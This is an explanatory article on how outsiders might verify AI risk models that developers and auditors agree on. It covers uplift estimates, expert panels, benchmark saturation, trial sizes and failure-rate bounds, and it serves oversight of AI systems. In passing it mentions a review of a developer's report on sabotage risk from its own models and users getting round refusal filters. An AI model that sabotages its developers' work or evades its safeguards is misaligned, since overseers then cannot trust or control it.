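# Independent verification of AI risk models agreed between developers and auditors

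## What is an AI risk model, and what do a developer and an auditor agree on?

An AI risk model is a set of scenarios that lead from an AI system to a harm, with an estimate of how likely and how severe each one is. Nuclear engineers have used such models since the 1970s, and banks and aircraft makers use similar ones. The practice is new in AI. Companies that sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI commit to modeling the systemic risks of their most advanced systems with "state of the art" methods. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which grew out of a workshop with 22 specialists, reports that the Code does not define those methods and that the field has no consensus on them.

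A developer can build a risk model alone or with an auditor, an outside body that also assesses the developer. When the two settle the scenarios, inputs or thresholds between themselves, the result is an agreed risk model. Regulators, insurers and the people who would bear the harm must then decide how far to trust a figure that two well-informed parties endorse. A verifier, a separate party not bound by the agreement, checks the model for them.

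### From a hazard to a figure

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes risk modelling as a combination of scenario building and risk estimation. Scenario building sets out the chain of events between a hazard and a harm, including what starts it, which conditions it needs, which steps follow in causal order, where a barrier may hold or fail, and what damage results. Risk estimation assigns a likelihood and a severity to that chain. Decision-makers need the scenario to know what the probability refers to, and the estimate to weigh the risk against a cost.

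*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) splits the risk from crimes that people commit with the help of AI into four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from each success. Modelers first estimate these factors for attackers who make little or no use of AI, as a baseline, and then estimate how an AI system would change each one. This change is called uplift, meaning how much the system improves a person's success at a harmful task compared with not having it.

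Both papers come from SaferAI, which builds risk models and grades companies on whether they have them, so this account comes from advocates of risk modelling. But the core idea is much older than SaferAI. Safety engineers have described risk as a scenario, its likelihood and its consequences since at least 1981.

In this invented example, 200 criminal groups each make 10 attacks a year on company networks. Five percent of the attacks succeed, and each success costs the victim $2 million. With a new AI system, each group makes 15 attacks a year and 8% succeed.

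Without the AI system: 200 × 10 × 0.05 × $2 million = $200 million a year

With the AI system: 200 × 15 × 0.08 × $2 million = $480 million a year

The added risk is $280 million a year. More attacks at the old success rate would have added $100 million, and better attacks at the old pace would have added $120 million. The remaining $60 million arises because the two effects multiply. A developer that assessed speed and skill separately would miss that $60 million, which is one reason Murray and colleagues give for building the whole model instead of assessing one capability at a time.

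Deciding what to do about the $280 million requires a risk tolerance, which is the greatest risk, stated as likelihood and severity, that is accepted in advance. In aviation, for example, the US regulator requires that failures which would prevent a safe landing occur less than once in a billion flight hours. In the invented example, the developer and the auditor agree on a tolerance of $250 million a year in added damage. The system exceeds it by $30 million, so the developer must strengthen its safeguards, hold the system back, or ask the auditor to look at the inputs again.

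The example is cruder than a real model because it uses averages, which combine likelihood and severity into a single figure. An extra 140 thefts of $2 million each cost $280 million a year, and a 1% annual chance of a $28 billion disaster has the same average cost. Murray and colleagues therefore estimate each factor as a range, simulate many years, and express the result as the probability that damage exceeds a given sum.

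### Capability tests, safety cases and compliance reviews

Developers already publish a good deal of material about risk, and most of it is something other than a risk model.

A capability test measures what an AI system can do, for instance what share of a set of hacking exercises it completes. Touzet and colleagues treat such a score as an input to a risk model, because it doesn't show how many criminals would use the system, whom they would attack or what a break-in costs. In the invented example, somebody has to derive the 8% success rate from a test score. In practice, this is done largely through expert elicitation, a structured procedure for obtaining probability estimates from specialists. The distinction between capability and risk matters because developers' frontier safety frameworks, their policies for handling catastrophic risks, mostly set thresholds for capabilities, so a company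 can stay below all of those thresholds without anyone having estimated the harm.

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given setting. Its builder starts from that conclusion and looks for the minimum evidence needed to support it, while the builder of a risk model starts from a hazard and traces what it could lead to. Touzet and colleagues take up an old objection by the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, that people who set out to prove a system safe tend to find the evidence for safety and overlook the rest. They accept that the two tools are complementary, since a risk model's output can serve as evidence in a safety case. The distinction is also less sharp now that some researchers attach probabilities to the claims in a safety case.

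In a compliance review, an outside party assesses whether a company follows its own safety framework. *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* examines these reviews in detail. They are useful, but if the framework requires a cyber test before each release, a company that runs the test complies regardless of what 200 criminal groups then do with the system.

### What the two parties can settle between themselves

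The developer and the auditor choose which scenarios the model covers. The invented model covers existing groups that break into company networks. It leaves out newcomers who could not mount an attack before, and it leaves out hospitals, where part of the harm is loss of life. The parties also choose the data, and police records, insurance claims and security firms' reports would each give a different baseline. Then they choose values for the factors, where small concessions have a large effect on the result. Each row of this table changes one figure in the example and keeps the others the same.

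| Change to the agreed model | Added damage per year | Against the $250 million tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| None | $280 million | $30 million over |
| With AI, 14 attacks per group instead of 15 | $248 million | $2 million under |
| With AI, 7% succeed instead of 8% | $220 million | $30 million under |
| Without AI, 6% succeed instead of 5% | $240 million | $10 million under |
| With AI, 50 new groups join the 200 | $400 million | $150 million over |
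| With AI, each success costs $3 million instead of $2 million | $520 million | $270 million over |

Nobody could call a figure of 14 attacks instead of 15 dishonest. The row on the baseline is the least obvious. A developer gains from a high estimate of crime before its product arrived, because the model then attributes less damage to the AI system.

The developer and auditor can also agree on the threshold and on whether it applies to each AI system or to the whole company. A tolerance of $250 million for each system would let a company release three systems that add $240 million each. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls a version of this problem "portfolio blindness". Developers run many models and variants at once, so an accurate audit of the best-behaved one can still give a false picture of the company.

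The developer and auditor also agree on what the auditor tests and what the public sees. They might agree that the auditor will check whether the system's filters refuse requests for attack code, but not whether a patient user can get round them. They might publish the $280 million figure and withhold the factors behind it. Brundage and colleagues found that developers typically give outsiders access to non-public information under bespoke contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, acknowledges in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) that testers who actively try to break the safeguards have an advantage over testers who follow a plan agreed beforehand, because the plan may miss weaknesses.

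Agreeing in advance also has a benefit, because a tolerance written down before the results come in is harder to change afterwards. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) argue in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that explicit tolerances help outsiders notice when a company has weakened its standards. Without an explicit tolerance, a company defines acceptable risk implicitly, through whatever safeguards it adopts. The benefit depends on outsiders being able to see the tolerance.

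### Three questions for a verifier

A verifier who receives the agreed model can ask whether the parties applied it correctly, whether the model is sound, and whether the tolerance is acceptable. People often use the word "verified" without distinguishing between these questions.

Correct application is the narrowest of the three. The verifier traces each input to its stated source, repeats the arithmetic, and checks that the AI system tested is the one customers use. The last check takes more work than it seems to, because a developer can change a filter or connect a new tool without changing the underlying model. Brundage and colleagues list such changes among the ordinary ways a correct audit goes out of date. Much of what the Frontier Model Forum calls confirmation is verification of this kind, especially replication, in which an assessor reruns the developer's own tests.

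Validation tests whether a model is sound enough for the decision it is used for. Suppose the invented model's estimate of $280 million could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction. That error would hardly matter if the developer's tolerance were $5 billion, but with a tolerance of $250 million, the developer could not use the model to decide whether to release the system. Validation also covers things missing from the model, which checking the existing inputs will not reveal.

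Whether $250 million is acceptable is a question about values, which modelling experts have no special authority to answer, and the victims of the extra attacks did not sign the agreement. Touzet and colleagues leave the choice of tolerance to policymakers and public deliberation. In one option they sketch, developers do the modelling, independent experts audit it, and a regulator compares the result with a tolerance set beforehand. The developer and the auditor could then still agree on the model, but they would not set the tolerance.

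Confirming that the parties applied the model correctly does not answer the other two questions. A verifier might recompute the $480 million to the dollar, find every input properly documented, and accurately report that the model was applied correctly, even though the AI system draws 50 new groups into crime and the real added damage is $400 million. Checking the model's application would not reveal this error, because the model never included the new groups. A sound model can also be applied incorrectly. If someone enters 7% where the evidence supports 8%, the result is wrong and the system passes at $220 million. Even a sound model, correctly applied, can show that a system meets a tolerance that most of the people exposed to the risk would reject.

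### Why agreement is weak evidence

A figure that a developer and an auditor agree on is sometimes safer than one from the developer alone, because an auditor with good access will catch mistakes that the developer's staff have stopped seeing. How much the agreement adds depends on whether the auditor could have reached a different answer.

Suppose the true success rate is 12%, but the developer's tests put it at 8% because the testers gave the AI system too little time on each task. The auditor reads the same test records and also arrives at 8%. The two would have agreed on 8% whether the true rate was 8% or 12%, so their agreement doesn't show which is correct. At 12%, the added damage would be $520 million, more than twice the tolerance.

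If two estimates are equally precise and their errors have a correlation of ρ, their average is as precise as the average of 2/(1 + ρ) independent estimates. That is two if the errors are uncorrelated, but only 1.05 if the correlation is 0.9, which is easy to imagine when both parties work from the same records. The second party's estimate then adds almost nothing. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026), a proposal for grading the independence of audits, applies similar reasoning to AI. If outside testers use AI models from the same family as those of the company under audit, or rely on logs that the company can rewrite, their checks provide less information than the same number of independent checks would.

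Shared data would lead the developer and auditor to agree honestly on a wrong figure, but their shared interests also push the figure down. The developer cannot release its system at an estimate of $280 million, and a long dispute would delay it. The auditor may want the engagement to end well and lead to another. Both are therefore better off with an estimate closer to $248 million, and they can move towards it without lying because the evidence is rarely precise enough to determine any factor to within one attack per group.

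An agreed figure can also hide earlier disagreement. If the developer began at 6% and the auditor at 10%, and they settled on 8%, the published result is $280 million. Their opening positions imply $160 million, well under the tolerance, and $400 million, far over it. An outsider would learn more from that range than from the compromise.

Agreement is stronger evidence when the parties reach it by different methods. The Frontier Model Forum says that confidence in an AI system's safety grows when several outside assessors, working independently and with different methods of their own choosing, reach similar conclusions. In the invented example, an auditor who had used insurance claims to estimate a success rate near 8%, before seeing the developer's tests, would have added independent evidence.

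### Which parts of this arrangement exist

Twelve developers had published safety frameworks by late 2025. Risk models exist in early form. Murray and colleagues applied their method to AI-assisted cyberattacks, but Jackson and colleagues still list who should build risk models and who should validate them as open questions. Explicit tolerances are rarer. Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria, and every company scored below 25% on defining a risk tolerance, often because the thresholds use words such as "severe" without a measurable condition. Those scores measure what companies wrote down, which may differ from what they do, but outsiders have little else to go on. The tolerance in the invented example, which is set in dollars and signed by an auditor, goes well beyond what the frameworks contain.

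Several organisations assess frontier systems for developers, mostly by testing what the systems can do. Brundage and colleagues reserve the word "audit" for rigorous third-party work with deep access to non-public information about the whole company, and wrote that this did not yet exist as of December 2025. They did count a few early cases at the lowest of their four levels of assurance. In one, METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, reviewed a report by the developer Anthropic on the risk of sabotage by its own models. METR examined Anthropic's own argument, but the two had not jointly agreed on a risk model, and no other party checked METR's work.

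Hardly any verifiers exist. Brundage and colleagues recommend an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the US board that oversees the accountants of listed companies. It would set standards for auditors and discipline them, but would not have to rework any particular risk model. A second proposal is for independent verification organisations, licensed bodies of experts that would assess AI systems against set criteria. Despite their name, they would mostly do the auditor's job. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) still describes them as envisioned, and proposes that each of their findings apply only to the system, uses and conditions named in the verification record.

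## Where do the numbers in an AI risk model come from?

In the invented model of 200 criminal groups, the developer and the auditor settled on an 8% success rate for criminals who use the new AI system. They had to infer that rate because the system is unreleased and nobody has yet committed a crime with it. They inferred it from calibration data, which are the observations and expert judgements used to set a model's numbers. The main kinds of calibration data differ in what they measure and in how much of them a verifier can check.

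| Calibration data | What it measures | Who holds it | How fast it ages | What a verifier can check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident records | Harm that has already happened | Police, insurers, security firms | Over years, but faster once attackers adopt AI | Counts against the original records, and which victims never report |
| Benchmark scores | The share of a fixed set of tasks that a system completes | Developers and benchmark makers | With each new system | Nearly everything, by rerunning the test |
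| Uplift trials | How much better people do with a system than without it | The researchers who ran the trial | With each new generation of systems | The registered plan, the raw results and any changes between them |
| Deployment logs | What users ask of a system and what it answers | The developer | Continuously, as users and filters change | Little, unless the developer grants access |
| Expert elicitation | What specialists believe | Whoever ran the panel | As soon as the evidence behind the answers is out of date | The questions, the raw answers and who was on the panel |

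Incident records are good evidence for the baseline but not for uplift. Murray and colleagues judge reports of AI-related incidents too scarce for quantitative work, and for biological weapons the lack of recent attacks gives only an upper bound. The records will also become less reliable for the baseline as criminals adopt AI. SaferAI took its baseline figures for cybercrime largely from the past two or three years, assuming that attackers then got little help from AI. Newer records will include AI-assisted crimes, so a modeller who relies on them will set the no-AI baseline too high. In the invented example, that error was enough to bring the system under its tolerance.

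Deployment logs come closest to showing real misuse, but they record requests, and a request for attack code is weak evidence of whether an attack followed or worked. They also miss open-weight models, which people can download and run on their own computers. The developer controls how much of the logs outsiders can see.

### From a scenario to a simulated total

In December 2025, SaferAI's researchers published a six-step method for combining these kinds of evidence. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied it to nine kinds of cyberattack.

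The modellers first choose scenarios. They combine types of attacker, target and method of attack, which gives 560 combinations for cybercrime, and discard those that are unrealistic, historically rare or near-duplicates. They also keep only scenarios in which they expect AI to make a noticeable difference. One of their main results is that AI systems available in late 2025 raised the estimated risk in seven of the nine scenarios. That proportion doesn't apply to cyberattacks in general, because the selection favoured attacks where AI would help. The preference for familiar attacks creates a bias in the opposite direction, because it leaves out new kinds that AI might make possible. Murray and colleagues acknowledge this second bias and defend it for a forecast of about a year.

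In the second step, they break each scenario into the same four factors as the invented example, and split the chance of success further, using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of the tactics that attackers use. Each tactic gets a probability on the condition that the previous ones worked, and the product is the chance that the whole attack succeeds. For a ransomware attack on a small business, their baseline gives 50% for running hostile code on the victim's machines, 70% for gaining administrator rights and 90% for collecting the victim's files:

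0.50 × 0.70 × 0.90 = 31.5% for these three tactics together

The third step is to set these baseline values. The modellers draft them from published statistics and case histories, and a specialist reviews each draft. To test the review, SaferAI falsified three of 12 probabilities, gave all 12 to one specialist, and warned him that some might be false. SaferAI had raised the first value above to 85% and the second to 90%, and cut the third to 25%. He objected to all three, which Murray and colleagues take as evidence that the process works.

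The result is less reassuring than it seems, because the specialist knew to look for false values, was only one person, and described both raised values as only "a little high". If SaferAI had falsified just those two, the product would have been 69%, more than double the original. With all three values falsified, it falls to 19%, because the errors partly cancel. A reviewer can therefore have only mild doubts about individual values even when the model's overall estimate is badly wrong.

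The falsified draft also shows that an accurate citation can be weak evidence for an estimate. The original supported its 50% with a statistic that 6% of one security firm's alerts concerned suspicious scripts. The false version cited the same 6% in support of 85%, on the argument that so few alerts must mean such scripts are hard to catch. A verifier who checked only whether the source existed and contained the number would have accepted both estimates.

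In the fourth step, the modellers look for measurements of AI systems that could indicate how each factor will change. They chose benchmarks because trials and expert attempts to misuse a system are expensive and apply only to the system tested. They kept Cybench and BountyBench, which have 40 tasks each, from about two dozen cybersecurity benchmarks. Neither tests social engineering (tricking people into giving up access), so the estimates for phishing are based on how well a system hacks software.

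The fifth step is expert elicitation, in which the panel estimates what each factor's value would be if a particular task were the hardest that an AI system could reliably solve. SaferAI follows the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), in which experts answer alone, discuss their answers as a group, and then answer alone again, without having to agree. For each value, they give the lowest and highest plausible figures, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lies within the range. A single scenario with ten factors and five levels of difficulty requires 50 such estimates from each expert in each round.

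In the last step, a computer fits a probability distribution to each answer and draws from the distributions many times. Each draw uses one randomly chosen expert's answers for every factor, so an expert's pessimism about the number of attacks stays paired with their pessimism about damage. The output is a distribution of possible yearly losses.

The shape of the distributions matters as much as the best guesses. For quantities such as the number of attacks, SaferAI uses a distribution whose mean is

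(lowest + 4 × best guess + highest) ÷ 6

Suppose an expert's best guess in the invented example is 15 attacks per group, with fitted limits of 10 and 32. The mean is (10 + 60 + 32) ÷ 6 = 17 attacks, which raises the added damage from $280 million to $344 million a year even though the best guess is still 15. Somebody who wanted a lower total could therefore trim the upper limits, which outsiders are less likely to notice than a change to the best guesses.

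Two simplifications also tend to lower the total. The model doesn't increase the number of attackers when attacks become more likely to succeed, although easier crime should attract more criminals. The experts' ranges cover uncertainty about the average attack, which leaves out much of the damage from rare, enormous ones. Murray and colleagues recommend modelling those rare attacks separately and advise against using their study's exact numbers for decisions yet.

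### What a benchmark score says about risk

The link between a benchmark and a risk is the weakest part of the method, and SaferAI had tested it on its own in March 2025. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) covers one step of one scenario, in which a criminal group that has already got into a large company's systems tries to create and deploy malware there. Professional forecasters in another study had estimated a 25% chance of success without AI.

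The researchers showed security specialists five tasks from Cybench, a set of exercises from hacking competitions. Cybench records the fastest human team's time on each task, and these times ranged from 7 minutes to five and a half hours. For each task, the specialists estimated the chance that the group would succeed if it had an AI system that could solve that task but none harder. They had seven and a half minutes to read and answer, five to discuss, and two and a half to revise.

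They put the chance of success at 30–35% with the AI systems of the time, and the estimates ranged from 40% to 65% for a system that could solve even the hardest tasks.

One limit is the small panel. Of 20 specialists invited, 11 accepted and seven answered every question, but the researchers removed two of those seven for misreading the question. Some participants said that seeing the tasks in order of difficulty had led them to raise their estimates each time. Participants also disagreed about what the question meant, for instance whether "can solve" meant once or consistently, and how well the company defended itself. The later cyberattack study dealt with several of these problems by giving experts weeks instead of minutes and by defining "can solve" as succeeding more than nine times in ten.

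Both versions are limited by the benchmark itself. A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score close to the maximum, and it then can't show further gains in capability. Suppose one system can just manage the hardest task and its successor can do far harder things. Both solve every task, so the model gives them the same risk estimate even though the successor is more dangerous. A saturated score therefore shows only the minimum a system can do. A score can also overstate capability if developers have trained a system on the benchmark's tasks, because it then rises without a matching gain in skill.

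For this reason, Murray and colleagues accept only benchmarks on which the best systems still score well below the maximum. But the best scores soon rise. In May 2024 OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 12.5% of Cybench, and by October 2025 the best score was above 50%. A risk model agreed in one year can therefore fail to detect further improvements in AI systems by the next, even if its numbers haven't changed.

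A verifier has good reason to rerun the benchmark, which is also the easiest part of the model to rerun. If the developer gave the system too little time or poor tools, the score is too low, and so is every factor derived from it in every scenario. Murray and colleagues expect that in a full model the chance of such an underestimate would matter more than any other parameter.

### How wide an interval a good trial leaves

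An uplift trial measures how people perform with AI, so nobody has to guess from a model's test score how much it would help a human attacker. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of novices doing laboratory biology, run at Active Site, a research organisation in Massachusetts. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading AI models, with safety filters off. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to complete tasks that together model the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

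The main outcome was completion of the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI completed them (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without AI (6.6%). The ratio of the first rate to the second is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

The trial's interval is too wide to show that AI gives novices no help. If a risk model starts from 10 successful novices a year without AI, the trial is compatible with anything from about 2 to 26 with AI, which includes both a large reduction in risk and a serious increase. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. By the usual formula, a trial would need roughly 250 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%, and this one already required a fully equipped laboratory for a summer.

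The secondary results suggest some uplift. In cell culture, the easiest of the core tasks, 68.8% of people succeeded with AI and 55.3% without, but the difference narrowly missed the conventional threshold for significance. People with AI were ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. The researchers also pooled all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated a typical improvement of 1.4 times, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the main outcome.

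Judging by their chat records, participants who used the AI models more heavily were not clearly more likely to succeed at cell culture. A developer that measured uplift by counting worrying conversations in its deployment logs would therefore be relying on a link that this trial did not find.

The trial's other limit is its age. Participants began with models released by June 2025 and got newer ones as they came out over the summer, the last of them four days before the trial ended. Hong and colleagues published the results in February 2026 and warn against using them as an estimate of the worst that frontier systems could do. If a developer cites the trial in support of a model released in late 2026, the evidence is about systems more than a year older. This is hard to avoid, since a trial of this size takes months to run and months to analyse.

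This trial gives a verifier unusually good information to check. The researchers registered their main outcome before the trial began. They disclose that after it ended, but before they knew who was in which group, they cut the success threshold for virus production to a fifth of the original. They also disclose that the developers' Frontier Model Forum helped fund the trial and had a seat on its advisory board, but had no authority over the design. These disclosures don't discredit the result, and they let outsiders judge for themselves whether the threshold change or the funding should count against it.

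### Testing the experts

Most of the values in a risk model still come from people's judgement, and a verifier can test how good that judgement is. The simplest way is to ask the experts questions whose answers they don't know but someone else does.

While the wet-lab trial was running, specialists and superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments) predicted that 12% of participants would finish the core tasks with the internet alone and 27% with AI. The 27% forecast meant about 21 people in the AI group would finish, but only four did. The forecasters clearly overestimated how many novices would succeed with AI. However, their forecasts implied that AI would multiply the completion rate by 2.25, which is within the trial's interval for that ratio. They may have been wrong about how hard the work is but roughly right about how much AI helps, and a risk model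 needs estimates of both.

Roger Cooke, a mathematician then at Delft, turned this kind of test into a system for weighting experts' judgments in the 1980s and early 1990s. Besides the questions under study, each expert answers a set of calibration questions with known answers, typically giving a 5th, a 50th and a 95th percentile for each. If an expert is well calibrated, about one true value in 20 should fall below the 5th percentile, nine between the 5th and 50th, nine between the 50th and 95th, and one above the 95th.

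Suppose that one expert's true values fall 1, 10, 8 and 1 across the four bands, and an overconfident colleague's fall 4, 6, 6 and 4. Cooke's calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would miss the ideal pattern by at least this much through bad luck. To compute it, the analyst compares

2N × Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ / pᵢ)

with a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. N is the number of questions, sᵢ the share of true values that fell in each band, and pᵢ the share that should have. The first expert scores about 0.97 and the second about 0.006.

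The analyst multiplies this score by a second one that rewards narrow ranges, so that experts can't earn a high weight by giving ranges too wide to be wrong. An expert whose calibration score falls below a cut-off gets no weight. Without a cut-off, the first expert would still get about 80 times as much weight as the overconfident one, even if the overconfident one scored twice as high for narrowness.

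Performance weighting can reduce a panel of nine experts to one or two on the basis of 20 questions, and this severity is both its appeal and the main complaint about it. The early evidence for the method was also flawed, because analysts often tested the weights on the same questions they had used to set them. The decision analyst Robert Clemen pointed this out in 2008 and, after holding questions back, found no convincing advantage over weighting everyone equally. Abigail Colson and Cooke later repeated the test with 33 newer studies, and performance weights did better in most of them. Cooke has an obvious stake in that result, but holding questions back was the right test. Weighted panels also tend to give narrower ranges, which are useful to a decision-maker if they are right.

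A harder objection for AI is that someone who can accurately estimate last year's ransomware payments may have no special insight into what criminals will do with a system that nobody has used yet. Good calibration questions would have to be closer to the quantity being estimated, such as questions about the unpublished results of an uplift trial or an insurer's latest claims. Murray and colleagues similarly propose registering predictions of the results of future uplift studies.

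SaferAI has not weighted its experts in this way. It gave them simple calibration exercises as practice, then gave every expert the same chance of selection in each simulated draw. The cyberattack study checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their estimates were further from the group's average, as someone aware of being an outlier might. The correlation varied from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another. These figures show how each expert's stated uncertainty related to their disagreement with the group, but as Murray and colleagues say, the whole panel might be far from the truth.

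### Who sits on the panel

If nobody tests the experts, the choice of experts can determine the result. The March 2025 pilot shows this best, because the organisers gave two groups of specialists the same material and put colleagues from the same organisation in different groups. They had split the specialists to keep the discussions manageable.

On the hardest task, the three remaining members of one group gave final estimates of 70%, 70% and 75%, while the two in the other both gave 38%. The first group thought that many criminals lack technical skill, so an AI system that could do such work would greatly improve their chances. The second thought that competition exercises are tidy puzzles and that real malware has to work in messier conditions. Murray and colleagues conclude that the biggest uncertainty may be about which measurements are relevant to the real world. More exercises of the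 same kind would not reduce that uncertainty.

The two views lead to very different results in the invented example. Suppose AI changes only the malware step of each attack, and each group of criminals still makes 15 attacks with the AI system. The overall success rate then rises from 5% in the same proportion as the success rate of that step.

| Panel | Malware step | Overall success | Added damage per year |
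|---|---|---|---|
| The cautious group | 25% to 38% | 7.6% | $256 million |
| The other group | 25% to about 72% | 14.3% | $660 million |

With a tolerance of $250 million, the developer has to find $6 million in savings if the first panel is used, and can't release if the second is used. A developer and an auditor who know the field will know roughly what each expert thinks, so they could influence the result by choosing whom to invite, without pressuring an expert or altering an answer.

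Discussion can make this worse. In the first group, one specialist began at 40% for the second-hardest task, heard two colleagues who were at 55% and 60%, and revised to 55%. The colleagues may have had better arguments, but after such a discussion the three similar answers are no longer independent evidence. The same doubt applies to a result in the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The range of forecasters' estimates of biological risk narrowed notably after they saw the trial's results and each other's forecasts. Since they received both together, it is hard to tell how much of the new agreement came from the results.

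The pool of experts is also small. For the cyberattack study, SaferAI approached 43 specialists. Nine took part, and they assessed only one of the nine scenarios. One gave an estimate with AI that was a third of the baseline without it, and another gave the same answer at every level of difficulty. The answers varied far more for quantities, such as the number of attackers, than for probabilities, partly because a probability cannot exceed 100%. Three of the nine named participants in the earlier pilot are co-authors of this later study, and one was a co-author of the pilot itself. Such overlap is normal in a young field, but it means that differently named panels may not provide independent checks.

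*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* used a larger panel of 46 specialists and 22 generalist forecasters. The median specialist put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI systems reached several hypothetical capabilities. A median from 46 people depends less on the choice of any one expert, but it is still an opinion about an event for which there is almost no record.

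SaferAI addresses the shortage by using language models as stand-in experts. It gave Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 five invented professional profiles, such as a specialist in simulated attacks, and collected an estimate from each. It used these estimates for the scenarios that no human panel had covered. One human specialist then looked through them for implausible values.

On the scenario that both humans and the language model estimated, the model's probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average. Its estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower, and the resulting increase in total risk could differ by more than a factor of ten. A developer that switched from people to language models halfway through an assessment could change the outcome by more than any safeguard would. The model's figures also varied less than the humans', but this is little evidence that they are accurate, because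 they came from five profiles of one model with the same training. In a few cases the estimated risk fell when the task got harder, which should be impossible given how the question was set up.

*Scalable Delphi* (2026) argues that expert panels simulated by a language model are cheap and fast enough to keep up with changing threats, and reproducible enough to audit. A verifier can rerun the model with different profiles in an afternoon, which nobody can do with nine specialists. Whether the forecasts are good enough is disputed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* argues that some AI systems now match the best human forecasters on the institute's own test. *Not So Fast*, from Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects that the comparison used a frozen human baseline and left out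 the team discussion and updating that make superforecasters accurate. Either way, the test covers questions whose answers eventually become known, which is not true of most values in an AI risk model.

### What a verifier needs to know about each number

A verifier can't repeat every panel and trial, so much of the verification depends on what the developer and the auditor wrote down when they chose each value. For the 8% success rate in the invented example, a sufficient record might look like this.

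| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Value and range | 8% of attacks succeed, plausibly 6% to 12% |
| Source | Nine security specialists, working from a benchmark score |
| Date | Panel in March, score from February, with the exact version of the AI system |
| Selection rule | Five years' experience with criminal attacks; 40 invited, nine accepted |
| Excluded data | Two specialists who misread the question; 9% with their answers included |
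| Who proposed the value | Developer 6%, auditor 10%, settled at 8% after the panel |

A risk model has to include the date of the evidence as well as the date of the estimate. A panel that met last month may have worked from a year-old benchmark score or from a trial of systems no longer in use.

The selection rule and the exclusions can both change a result without this being visible in the result itself. The March 2025 pilot is more open than most work in the field and publishes its experts' individual answers. Even so, it gives only five answers for the hardest task, averaging 58%, and an outsider can't see what the two excluded specialists thought. If both had agreed with the cautious group, the average would have been 52%, and if both had answered 75%, it would have been 63%. The researchers had a sensible reason for excluding them, but a verifier would still want to see the average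 with and without them.

The parties are least likely to volunteer the last entry. People who review a proposed number tend to adjust it instead of starting afresh. In SaferAI's falsification test, the specialist who saw 85% suggested about 60%, while the original draft had said 50%. Nobody knows the true value, so this proves little by itself, but it gives a verifier reason to ask whether the auditor estimated the figure before or after seeing the developer's. If the developer proposed every value and the auditor accepted each one as reasonable, the auditor has approved the developer's model without contributing any estimates of its own.

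## How can an outsider test a model of events that have rarely happened?

A verifier who has a complete record of where each number came from must still check whether the model built on those numbers is accurate. People can check most forecasts against what happens later, but for a catastrophe that has never happened, they have no outcomes to compare with the forecast. Testing the AI system in a laboratory only works for failures that are fairly common.

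### How many clean trials it takes

If a tester runs an AI system n times and sees no failures, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n. If each run fails with probability p, the chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n (the 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded). A hundred clean runs support a failure rate below 3%, and supporting a rate below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean runs.

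*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), a study of self-driving cars, explains that 95% confidence in a bound means a system with a failure rate above it would have had at most a 5% chance of passing the test. People easily misread this as being 95% sure that the rate is below the bound.

A system that is safe enough can also fail this test. One that fails once in 20,000 runs, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of completing 30,000 runs without a failure. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) gives a formula that allows for occasional failures. With it, a tester who expects one failure in 20,000 runs and wants to confirm a limit of one in 10,000 needs about 77,000 runs.

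Prior knowledge can reduce these numbers. Suppose a system fails either once in 10,000 runs or once in 1,000, and an assessor thinks the two equally likely. After 3,000 clean runs, the assessor can be 94% sure that the system is the safer kind. An assessor who initially gave the safer kind only a 10% chance would be just 62% sure after the same test. Under the self-driving study's method, assessors therefore state only what they can defend, such as 80% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, and then calculate using the least favourable assumptions consistent with that statement. In an agreed risk model, the developer and the auditor would choose the starting belief, so a verifier has good reason to ask for this conservative calculation.

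### Why trials of an AI system are seldom independent or typical

The 3/n bound assumes that every run is an independent draw with the same chance of failure. But 30,000 runs of an AI system might consist of 300 tasks run 100 times each. If the system always does the same thing on the same task, the tester has only 300 independent trials, and the upper bound is 1% instead of 0.01%.

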